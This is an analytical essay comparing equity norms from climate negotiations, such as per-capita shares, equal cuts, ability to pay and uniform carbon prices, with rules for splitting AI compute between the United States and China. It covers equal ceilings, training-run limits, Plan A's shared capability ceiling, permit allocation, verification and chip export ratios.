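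| Party | Equal emissions per person | Equal percentage cuts | Costs in proportion to current emissions | Ability to pay | Cheapest for that party in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 40% | 51% | 78% | 56% | Costs in proportion to current emissions |
| Developing countries, including China | 60% | 29% | 61% | 66% | Equal emissions per person |
| United States | 36% | 61% | 41% | 30% | Ability to pay |

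The percentages are the shares of respondents who expected that party to support the norm to a high or very high degree. For the European Union, the United States and Russia (the fourth party), respondents expected less support for a norm the more it would cost. There was no significant link between cost and expected support for the developing countries, a group that includes both China and much poorer states with different interests.

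The United States fits the overall result less well. Ability to pay was its cheapest norm only because the model assumed that China and others would grow quickly by 2020, and few respondents expected the US government to support it. The survey also measured countries' reputations, not their negotiating positions. Only about 4 percent of respondents, or around ten people, lived in the United States, so the answers about it mostly show how experts in other countries saw American policy.

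Those experts were more likely to see self-interest in others than in their own side. Among respondents from the European Union, 97 percent thought material self-interest was an important reason for the developing countries' position, compared with 75 percent of respondents from those countries. Similarly, 71 percent of respondents from developing countries saw self-interest in the European Union's position, compared with 52 percent of Europeans. An American negotiator will probably discount a Chinese argument for parity in the same way, even if the Chinese negotiator believes it.

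*On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2007) uses a model to show that, when many countries negotiate, a party may gain by supporting a rule that hurts its own side if the rule hurts a stronger rival more. With only two parties this can't happen, and each should back whichever rule gives it the larger share. Fairness arguments between the United States and China should therefore be more predictable than those at a climate summit.

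The best direct comparison of the two countries is *A Fair Share* (Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues, 2010). In late 2009 the researchers surveyed 909 Americans online and 1,264 people in four Chinese cities. They told respondents to assume that the world would cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent. Each respondent then chose four times between two options, each combining a rule for sharing the cost with a yearly household bill. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each rule was worth to a household compared with the average of the four.

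| Rule for sharing the cost | Share paid by countries like the United States | Share paid by countries like China | Worth to an American household | Worth to a Chinese household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | +$141 |
| Equal right to emit per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Ability to pay | 47% | 29% | +$9 | +$90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | +$22 | −$154 |

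The Chinese ranked the rules exactly by what each would cost their country, with the cheapest first. The Americans nearly did the same, but they disliked the equal right to emit even more than historical responsibility, although historical responsibility would have cost them more. The rule the Americans liked best was the one the Chinese liked least.

Chinese respondents also cared more than Americans about which rule was chosen. The gap between their best and worst rules was worth almost $300 a year to them, about 2 percent of household income, but they would pay only about $100 a year for the emissions cut itself. Americans would pay about $340 for the cut, and the gap between their best and worst rules was worth $44. For the Chinese, a climate deal on bad terms could therefore be worse than no deal. If Chinese citizens felt the same way about AI, their government would find it hard to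 win support for a treaty that made the world safer but kept China at a tenth of the American limit.

These results may reflect the fact that the survey showed people what share of the cost each rule would give to countries like theirs, but negotiators also know what each rule would cost. The answers were hypothetical, and the Chinese sample was entirely urban and had far more graduates than the population. Among Americans, though, education did not make people more even-handed. Graduates valued the rule that favoured their country at $34 a year, compared with $16 for other Americans.

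Both groups ranked ability to pay second. Carlsson and colleagues saw faint hope in this, because both sides may accept a rule that neither likes best.

Knowing about the past can also change what people agree to. *Information about historical emissions drives the division of climate change mitigation costs* (2023) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants divided the cost of dealing with emissions that an earlier pair had caused. Among pairs who reached a deal, the correlation between the proposer's share of the cost and the proposer's share of past emissions was 0.86 with information about that history and 0.42 without it. So self-interest doesn't fully explain the agreements, and a norm has more influence when both sides know the facts behind it.

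### The case for the same terms for everyone

Countries can reach agreement even when they have different ideas of fairness. Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, noticed that environmental treaties usually give very different countries the same percentage cut. Twenty-one nations agreed to reduce their sulphur emissions by 30 percent. The eight countries around the North Sea agreed to cut dioxins and heavy metals by 70 percent, and the six around the Baltic agreed to halve the chemicals and nutrients they released into it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 started with a 50 percent cut in the gases that damage the ozone layer.

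These cuts are often inefficient, since removing a tonne may cost one country a few dollars and another several hundred. Parson and Zeckhauser argued that negotiators accept the waste because they need a simple rule. Without one, every country can plead a special case. Japan can say that it already uses little energy for its income, Canada that it is big and cold, and the United States that it defends the world. Negotiators could in theory agree that three countries will cut in the ratio 1 to 1.32 to 1.73, but each country would keep pushing for a slightly better number. The same ratio might survive if it followed from a principle, such as cuts in proportion to national income.

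They knew of only one recent environmental deal that negotiators had reached by haggling over each country's number, a European directive on emissions from power plants and other large combustion plants. It took five years of twice-weekly meetings.

Their argument favours an equal percentage cut as much as an equal ceiling, although only the ceiling would remove the leader's advantage in compute. Countries accept a rough rule when it costs them little, but Parson and Zeckhauser warned that they might not when the stakes are higher. Some forecasts put the losses from strict carbon limits near 10 percent of a nation's income, and Parson and Zeckhauser expected governments facing such losses to look closely at who was paying. Kyoto and Paris support this, because neither used one percentage for everyone. The stakes in limiting compute are surely closer to those for carbon than for sulphur.

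In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that countries should negotiate a single minimum price on carbon, because a treaty with a separate quota for each country has too many numbers to settle. Each government would keep the money it raised.

A common price also gives each country a reason to want a strong treaty. Suppose that every tonne of emissions cut anywhere saves each of two countries $20 in damage. Acting alone, each would cut until the next tonne cost it $20. If the two are alike and must choose one price, each would want $40, because the other country would match every extra tonne it cut, saving it $40 in damage. That is also the best price for the two together. But if one country would do four-fifths of the cutting at any price, it would want only $25, and the other would want $100.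 So the two could still disagree about the level, as they could under parity.

Poorer countries can reply that they often burn more coal for each dollar they earn, so the same carbon price costs them a larger share of their income, and that an equal percentage cut stops them from growing as others already have. Groot and Swart (2017), in *Climate change control*, compared seven rules and found that poor regions prefer a global permit market designed to be best for the world as a whole, because it also transfers income from rich to poor. Rich countries tend to resist those transfers. In the model Lange and colleagues used, equal permits per person were the most expensive rule for the United States, Russia and the European Union alike.

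The ozone treaty shows that uniform terms and transfers can work together. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the worst chemicals and set up a fund to help those countries pay their costs. China and India joined only after that. But the sums were small compared with what a carbon treaty would require, and substitutes for the chemicals were available.

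### What would each yardstick give the United States and China?

The same disagreement over norms would come up in talks on compute, where each side could pick the yardstick that suited it.

| Yardstick | United States to China | American share | The argument for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 7 to 1 | 88% | Limits should reflect what each side has built |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 1.6 to 1 | 61% | A larger economy has more use for AI |
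| Equal ceiling | 1 to 1 | 50% | Sovereign states are equals |
| GDP at purchasing power | 1 to 1.3 | 43% | Goods and services are cheaper in China |
| Population | 1 to 4 | 20% | Every person has the same claim |

The compute ratio comes from Epoch AI, which counts chips by location and computing power. The GDP ratios use the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, which put the American economy at about $30.6 trillion and the Chinese economy at $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates, or $41 trillion at purchasing power parity. The United States has about 340 million people and China about 1.4 billion.

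Three of these yardsticks are easier to measure than compute is, but they are not neutral. GDP at market rates depends on the exchange rate, so China's economy fell from about three-quarters the size of the American one in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2025, even though it grew faster in real terms. Governments can also use GDP in opposite ways, since a high income is a reason to pay more in climate talks, while a large economy is a reason to receive more in the table.

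The range could be wider still. Counting chips by owner would favour the United States by about 14 to 1. At the other end, *Tracking country-level mitigation progress using NGHGI-consistent carbon budgets* (2026) includes a formula that gives poorer countries extra room to emit. With populations and incomes, a country's allocation is proportional to

$$P_i\times\left(\frac{Y_i}{P_i}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

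where the choice of $\sigma$ is a moral judgement. (The published version uses totals added up over many years.) At $\sigma=0$, everyone gets the same amount. At the usual setting of 0.5, with today's incomes at purchasing power, the split between the United States and China would be about 1 to 7, almost the reverse of the present ratio for compute.

An equal ceiling lies between the yardsticks that favour the United States and those that favour China. If negotiators gave equal weight to compute, the two measures of GDP, and population, the United States would get 53 percent, or 1.1 to 1. *Self-preservation strategy for approaching global warming targets in the post-Paris Agreement era* (2020), a climate modelling paper, similarly averages four norms to set each region's weight. But the choice of measures can favour one side. Adding electricity generation, where China leads by more than 2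 to 1, would put China ahead, and counting chips by owner would move the result back towards the United States.

The table suggests that parity has an advantage most compromises lack, though it doesn't prove that parity is fair. Parson and Zeckhauser pointed out that a compromise between two principles usually loses the simplicity that made either of them useful, as a ratio of 5.5 to 1 would. Parity falls between the rival claims but is also a simple principle. A Chinese delegation could therefore raise population to make an equal ceiling look moderate, without expecting to win four times the American limit. An American delegation could answer that the yardsticks aren't equally relevant, because training AI systems depends on chips rather than population.

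### Sharing a burden and sharing power

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the United States has no climate reason to object more to a Chinese tonne than to an American one. It worries about cost, and about factories and jobs moving to countries without limits, which was part of the Senate's objection in 1997. With AI, the other side's permitted compute may itself be a threat. An American government could accept that China had a fair claim to more chips and still refuse to allow them, because China could use them against the United States.

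The losing side would be much harder to compensate in an AI deal than in a climate deal. A country that gets too few emissions permits can buy more without making anyone less secure. If the United States bought part of China's compute quota, it would be buying a larger lead, and China would have to decide what price would make up for that. Trading quotas would also immediately undo an equal ceiling. Money can make up for lost economic growth, but neither government is likely to sell what it regards as its security.

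The argument from historical responsibility is also much weaker for AI than for climate. Past emissions are still in the air and causing harm, so the countries that produced them owe something to the rest, whereas past computing has mostly left behind knowledge, some of which has spread to the follower. The follower could still ask for compensation for export controls, but lifting them would address that complaint more directly than a larger quota would.

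A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves money and leaves others to do the work, but it still suffers from a warmer world, and no country expects to win by emitting the most. A government that expects to win an AI race has a much better fallback, so appeals to fairness have less influence on it. Agreeing on a fair rule is therefore probably harder for AI than for climate, where 30 years of talks haven't produced a common rule for sharing out emissions.

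Claims based on population make more sense for some uses of compute than for others. The benefits of running AI systems for doctors, schools and companies grow roughly in proportion to population, so China could reasonably ask for more chips to serve its 1.4 billion people. Training the most powerful systems matters more for the balance between the two states, so the case for treating them as equals is stronger there. A treaty could in principle apply a different standard to each use. But the same chips can do both, so inspectors would have to check what data centres were doing as well as how many chips they held.

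## Can a rule be equal in form and unequal in effect?

Equal percentage cuts in emissions leave every country's share unchanged, although they sound like a shared sacrifice. Rules for compute can mislead in the same way, and compute grows so fast that the effect may show only after a few years. The table again uses a leader with 100 units and a follower with 10. It assumes that the follower can at most double its stock each year, that the leader builds as much as the rule allows, and that unused headroom carries over.

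| Rule | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| Each may double every year | 800 | 80 | 10 to 1 | 720 |
| Each may add 20 units a year | 160 | 70 | 2.3 to 1 | 90 |
| Ceiling of 100 for each | 100 | 80 | 1.25 to 1 | 20 |
| Leader stays at 100, follower adds 9 units a year | 100 | 37 | 2.7 to 1 | 63 |

The first four rules are worded the same for both countries, but two of them leave the follower ten times behind the leader and another brings it nearly level.

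### The same growth rate for both

If the leader starts with 100 units of compute and the follower with 10, and each doubles its compute every year as the rule allows, the leader adds 100 units in the first year and the follower adds 10. After three years the follower has 80 units, still fewer than the leader started with. The ratio remains 10 to 1, but the gap has grown from 90 units to 720.

The leader can easily defend this rule because it applies a single percentage to both sides. The follower can answer that it gets one new chip for every ten the leader gets. In the bargaining example, where racing carried a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, the follower needed 13 percent of the compute to do as well as it would by racing. Equal growth keeps its share at 9 percent for as long as the treaty lasts, so it refuses, as it refused the freeze.

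Ten to one is also the best ratio the follower can hope for under this rule, because a cap on growth restrains only a side that could have grown faster. If the follower's chipmakers managed only 60 percent growth a year, it would have 41 units after three years against the leader's 800, a ratio of about 20 to 1, even though both sides had complied with the treaty.

Small differences in growth rates compound quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's Plan A, imagines the United States growing by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be nine times larger. Negotiators could instead let the follower's compute grow by 150 percent a year and the leader's by 100 percent. That would erase a 10-to-1 lead in a little over ten years, but the two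 sides would be under different rules.

### A ceiling at the leader's level

Under an equal ceiling of 100 units, the follower needs 3.3 doublings to draw level. In the bargaining example the leader refused parity, which was worth 0.45 to it against 0.48 from racing. But that calculation assumed equal compute from the first day. If the follower doubles its stock once a year, the leader holds 74 percent of the two sides' compute on average while the follower catches up. Over a treaty of $T$ years (3.3 or more), the leader's average share is about

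$$0.5+\frac{0.8}{T}.$$

The leader needs an average share of 53.3 percent to do as well as it would by racing, so it would sign any treaty that lasted up to 24 years. If the follower doubled its compute only every two years, which may be closer to what China's chipmakers can manage, the limit would be 48 years. This calculation holds only if influence builds up year by year. If influence depends instead on who has more compute when AI reaches some decisive level, or when the treaty collapses, the leader should consider its final share rather than its average.

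National totals also hide how each country divides its chips among projects. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written for an earlier scenario, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, or a fifth of the American total. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute into one national project. Under a freeze at 100 and 10, that project would have about 7 units, while an American company with Google's share would have 20. Once both countries had reached a ceiling of 100, the Chinese project would have 67 units and the American company would still have 20. The American government could also merge its companies' efforts, but that would be a drastic step. A leading country that feared the largest single project would want to limit the size of projects as well as the national total.

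### The same limit on each training run

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty with the same training limits for every country (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

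These limits are low. If an H100 performs about a quadrillion operations per second in practice, a hundred of them would reach the upper limit in about four months, and 16 would take two years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. If China has the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated, it could in principle do the largest legal run in about six minutes. The leader's tenfold advantage in chips would therefore not let it train a better system, though it could train more systems and serve more users.

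The draft is less equal than it looks because it would let people keep using present AI systems. American companies would keep theirs, which are some months ahead, while Chinese companies could no longer train anything to match them. Better training methods might close the gap within the limit, but the draft also restricts research on those methods. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that this freezes the American lead, yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among their plan's drawbacks. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the lead would remain but be much less useful if nobody could build on it.

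The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Other countries would accept the same limits with less say over them, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering those countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return.

Whether the leader would sign depends on what it wants to protect. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. In the bargaining example, a leader that cared only about influence would accept that risk, because racing would be worth 0.72 to it, while a halt that removed all danger and left the two sides equal would be worth 0.50. A leader would prefer the halt only if it believed that more than two-thirds of the value of a safe future lies in things both countries would enjoy in full, whichever had more influence. Someone mainly worried about human extinction may well believe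 that, but governments that talk about winning a race probably don't.

Negotiators could also combine an equal limit on each run with a freeze on national totals. Suppose that a fraction $w$ of influence depends on having the best system, which the run limit makes equal, and the rest depends on total compute, which stays at 10 to 1. The leader's share of influence is then

$$0.5w+0.91(1-w).$$

At a 40 percent risk from racing, both sides prefer this deal to racing whenever $w$ is between about 10 and 92 percent. If $w$ is one-half, the leader gets 70 percent, which happens to match Nash's solution. The inputs are invented, but the range is wide enough that they don't need to be exact. The deal also lets the follower point to an equal limit on the most powerful systems while the leader keeps its chips.

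The follower would need proof that the leader wasn't using its extra chips for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other, while the group's link to the outside would carry enough data for users' questions and answers but not for training across many groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips. They warn that without a restriction like this, several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could cooperate on a single large training run.

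### One ceiling that rises for both

Plan A also puts both countries under one limit, but lets it rise. As Alexander describes it, the plan sets a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and both countries raise it at the same rate and at the same time. A shared ceiling lets the country further below it catch up, whereas if each country's compute grew at the same rate from its own starting point, the ratio between them would stay the same.

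How soon it catches up depends on how much the ceiling slows the leader. If the follower is $g$ months behind and the ceiling rises at a fraction $k$ of the pace at which both could otherwise advance, the follower reaches it after

$$\frac{g}{1-k}$$

months. With the lead of six and a half months that the Institute for Progress found, that means 13 months if the ceiling rises at half speed, and more than five years if it rises at nine-tenths. So a gentle slowdown would preserve the American lead for years and a strict one would soon remove it, though the rule treats both countries alike. The follower would take longer if much of its progress came from the leader's ideas, as in Gan's model.

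Alexander expects China to accept because it is losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would be in its favour. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that this makes American acceptance the problem instead. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which Friedman thinks are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

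Other critics doubt that China would get enough. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses on the forum LessWrong, reports that a commentator called Yishan thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that enshrined American superiority. Another reader objected that China would never agree to stay a year behind, and would demand parity or at least the right to build up to it. The United States, the reader added, would then have used up its whole lead. If China insists on parity and the United States insists on staying ahead, they may find no deal that both would sign. The survey concedes that acceptable terms will be hard to find, but argues that peace deals have often looked impossible until the pressure became great enough.

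Someone also has to decide when the ceiling moves. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, quotes a scene from the plan in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. More generally, a practice is banned when most nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic argues that governments wouldn't put their economies at each other's mercy without a better way to settle disputes, and that any fixed procedure acceptable to one of the two would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

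One of Plan A's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation. But if clout decides those disputes, the stronger side has more say over how high the ceiling is, and so over how long its lead lasts. The creator also said that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If so, the United States is the side that needs persuading, and control over the pace is one of the few things in Plan A that might persuade it.

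### Dividing the permits

Plan A limits compute separately from capability. According to the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review also on LessWrong, the participating countries cap their total production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. That much compute is more than 200 times the world's stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, so the cap limits growth but is far from a freeze. Companies need permits, which cost around $200,000 per robot. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and sees no Schelling point for the balance.

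*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the scenario rebalances countries' shares of robots rather than simply preserving their starting positions. The split of permits matters even though both countries face the same capability ceiling, because it decides how many copies of equally good systems each can run. In the scenario, AI systems take over most office work in the 2030s, so a country with ten times the permits could then have roughly ten times the artificial workforce. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, reads the plan as an attempt to stop any one laboratory or nation from exclusively controlling superintelligent systems. A permanent tenfold lead in permits would fit badly with that aim.

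Inspections can also favour one side even when they work equally well on both. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If each hid the remaining 1.5 percent, the leader would have 1.5 units for a secret project and the follower would have 0.15. The follower therefore has reason to ask for a limit on the number of chips that inspectors may miss, rather than the percentage, or for the leader to be inspected more strictly.

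### Equality on a schedule

Negotiators who can't agree on a ratio can agree to change it over time, as the contraction and convergence proposal would have done for emissions. In the last row of the table, the leader stays at 100 units while the follower adds 9 a year and catches up after ten years. The leader could then tell its public that it kept a large lead through the 2030s, and the follower could say that it had won parity.

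On the earlier numbers, neither side would prefer the treaty throughout. The follower would do better by racing for the first seven months, until it had about 15 units. The leader would do better by racing from the ninth year onwards, when the follower passed 87 units. So the leader would have a reason to leave after its best years under the treaty, just before it had to accept equality. The follower would foresee this and give less weight to the last steps of the schedule. It would worry more if the leader could destroy its new data centres on the way out, as Plan A allows.

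A schedule that stopped when the follower had 80 units would leave the leader with 56 percent, enough to keep it in the treaty. But stopping at 5 to 4 gives up the equality that made the schedule attractive to the follower, and a Chinese government would have to explain why the treaty stopped so close to it. The follower might do better to ask for its largest additions in the early years, so that it would already have most of the promised compute if the leader left.

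### Paying the follower to accept less

The leader could also keep its ratio by offering something in return, as the United States did in 1922 when it agreed to limit its Pacific bases. In the example, a 10 to 1 freeze is worth 0.082 to the follower, and racing is worth 0.12, so a transfer of 0.038 would make up the difference. To give the follower the 0.27 it would get under Nash's solution, the leader would have to transfer 0.188. The leader would still do better than by racing, because a freeze is worth 0.82 to it and racing only 0.48. In theory, a 10 to 1 freeze with that transfer leaves both sides exactly as well off as a ratio of 7 to 3.

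This assumes that the follower can rely on getting what it is promised. Suppose the leader promises access to its best AI systems, and the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader will cut off that access before it is worth anything. The leader would have to promise twice as much. It could still match the follower's fallback, but getting the follower to 0.27 would take a promise worth 0.376. A leader that meant to keep its word would then be left with about 0.44 and would rather race.

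The follower has good reason to be wary of depending on the leader's AI. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) lists what the United States or China could do to states that came to depend on their AI, including restricting service, stealing data and withholding the most advanced capabilities. A copy of the trained system would be safer for the follower, because the leader couldn't take it back. But the leader would be reluctant to hand over copies, because doing so would end its advantage in ability, which is a large part of what the lower limit was meant to protect.

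What a country gets for accepting limits also depends on whether it could race. In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China agree to follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but they have little formal say. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since those countries couldn't do much with AI on their own. China could race, so it gets a common ceiling with the United States instead of a portion of the wealth.

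Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify countries' AI regulation, and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. The test would be the same for every country, but the United States and its allies could carry out the most powerful training runs in a joint project. China is one of the five countries that the nuclear treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, but under an arrangement like this it would not be among the privileged countries. It also makes some of its own chips, so the threat of losing imports would put less pressure on it than on almost any other country.

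The leader would weigh any such offer against making no deal. Scher and Thiergart point out that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security around trained models preserve the American lead. Washington could then regulate the most advanced AI at home without fearing, at least for a while, that someone else would build it. A government that believed this would see little point in paying China to stay behind. Paying would look worthwhile only if the government doubted that the controls would hold for long.

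### A ratio that one side sets alone

The United States already has a proportional rule, although China never agreed to it. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). In January the Commerce Department issued a rule that lets officials consider licenses case by case for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200. The rule caps sales of each chip to China at half of what American customers buy. The Institute for Progress estimated that up to a million chips could go to China under the rule (*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026).

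If a rule like this covered all new compute, it would narrow the ratio quite fast. Suppose that the leader doubles its stock every year and the follower may add half as much as the leader does:

| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 3.3 to 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 2.5 to 1 | 240 |
| 3 | 800 | 360 | 2.2 to 1 | 440 |

The ratio approaches 2 to 1 whatever the two sides start with, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. After the first year, both sides would prefer these terms to racing at a 40 percent risk. So a proportional rule for additions can be much better for a follower than equal growth, even though it explicitly gives the leader twice as many new chips.

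The real rule does far less because it covers only older chips and doesn't allow China to have newer ones such as the B200, which American companies are buying. *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cap at the equivalent of 900,000 H200s, compared with about 390,000 that Huawei might make in 2026. Buying them all would roughly triple what Chinese companies could otherwise add that year. But an H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so if China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the United States ten times as many, the purchase would only bring the ratio down to about 7.6 to 1, before counting the newer chips American companies would add in the meantime.

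The previous administration had already written such a formula. Its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 capped chip exports to a large middle group of countries and required big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, as a government can do at any time with a formula it wrote alone.

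This helps to explain why China hasn't rushed to use the headroom. FDD reported in December that Chinese authorities would limit sales of some of the approved chips and exclude them from subsidies. According to an article on Fudan University's website, Trump said as he left Beijing on 15 May that China hadn't approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. He also said that something could still happen, but orders were still few in November. Chinese companies may have had commercial reasons too, since the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. But the more work they moved onto American chips, the more it would hurt them if Washington changed the rule again.
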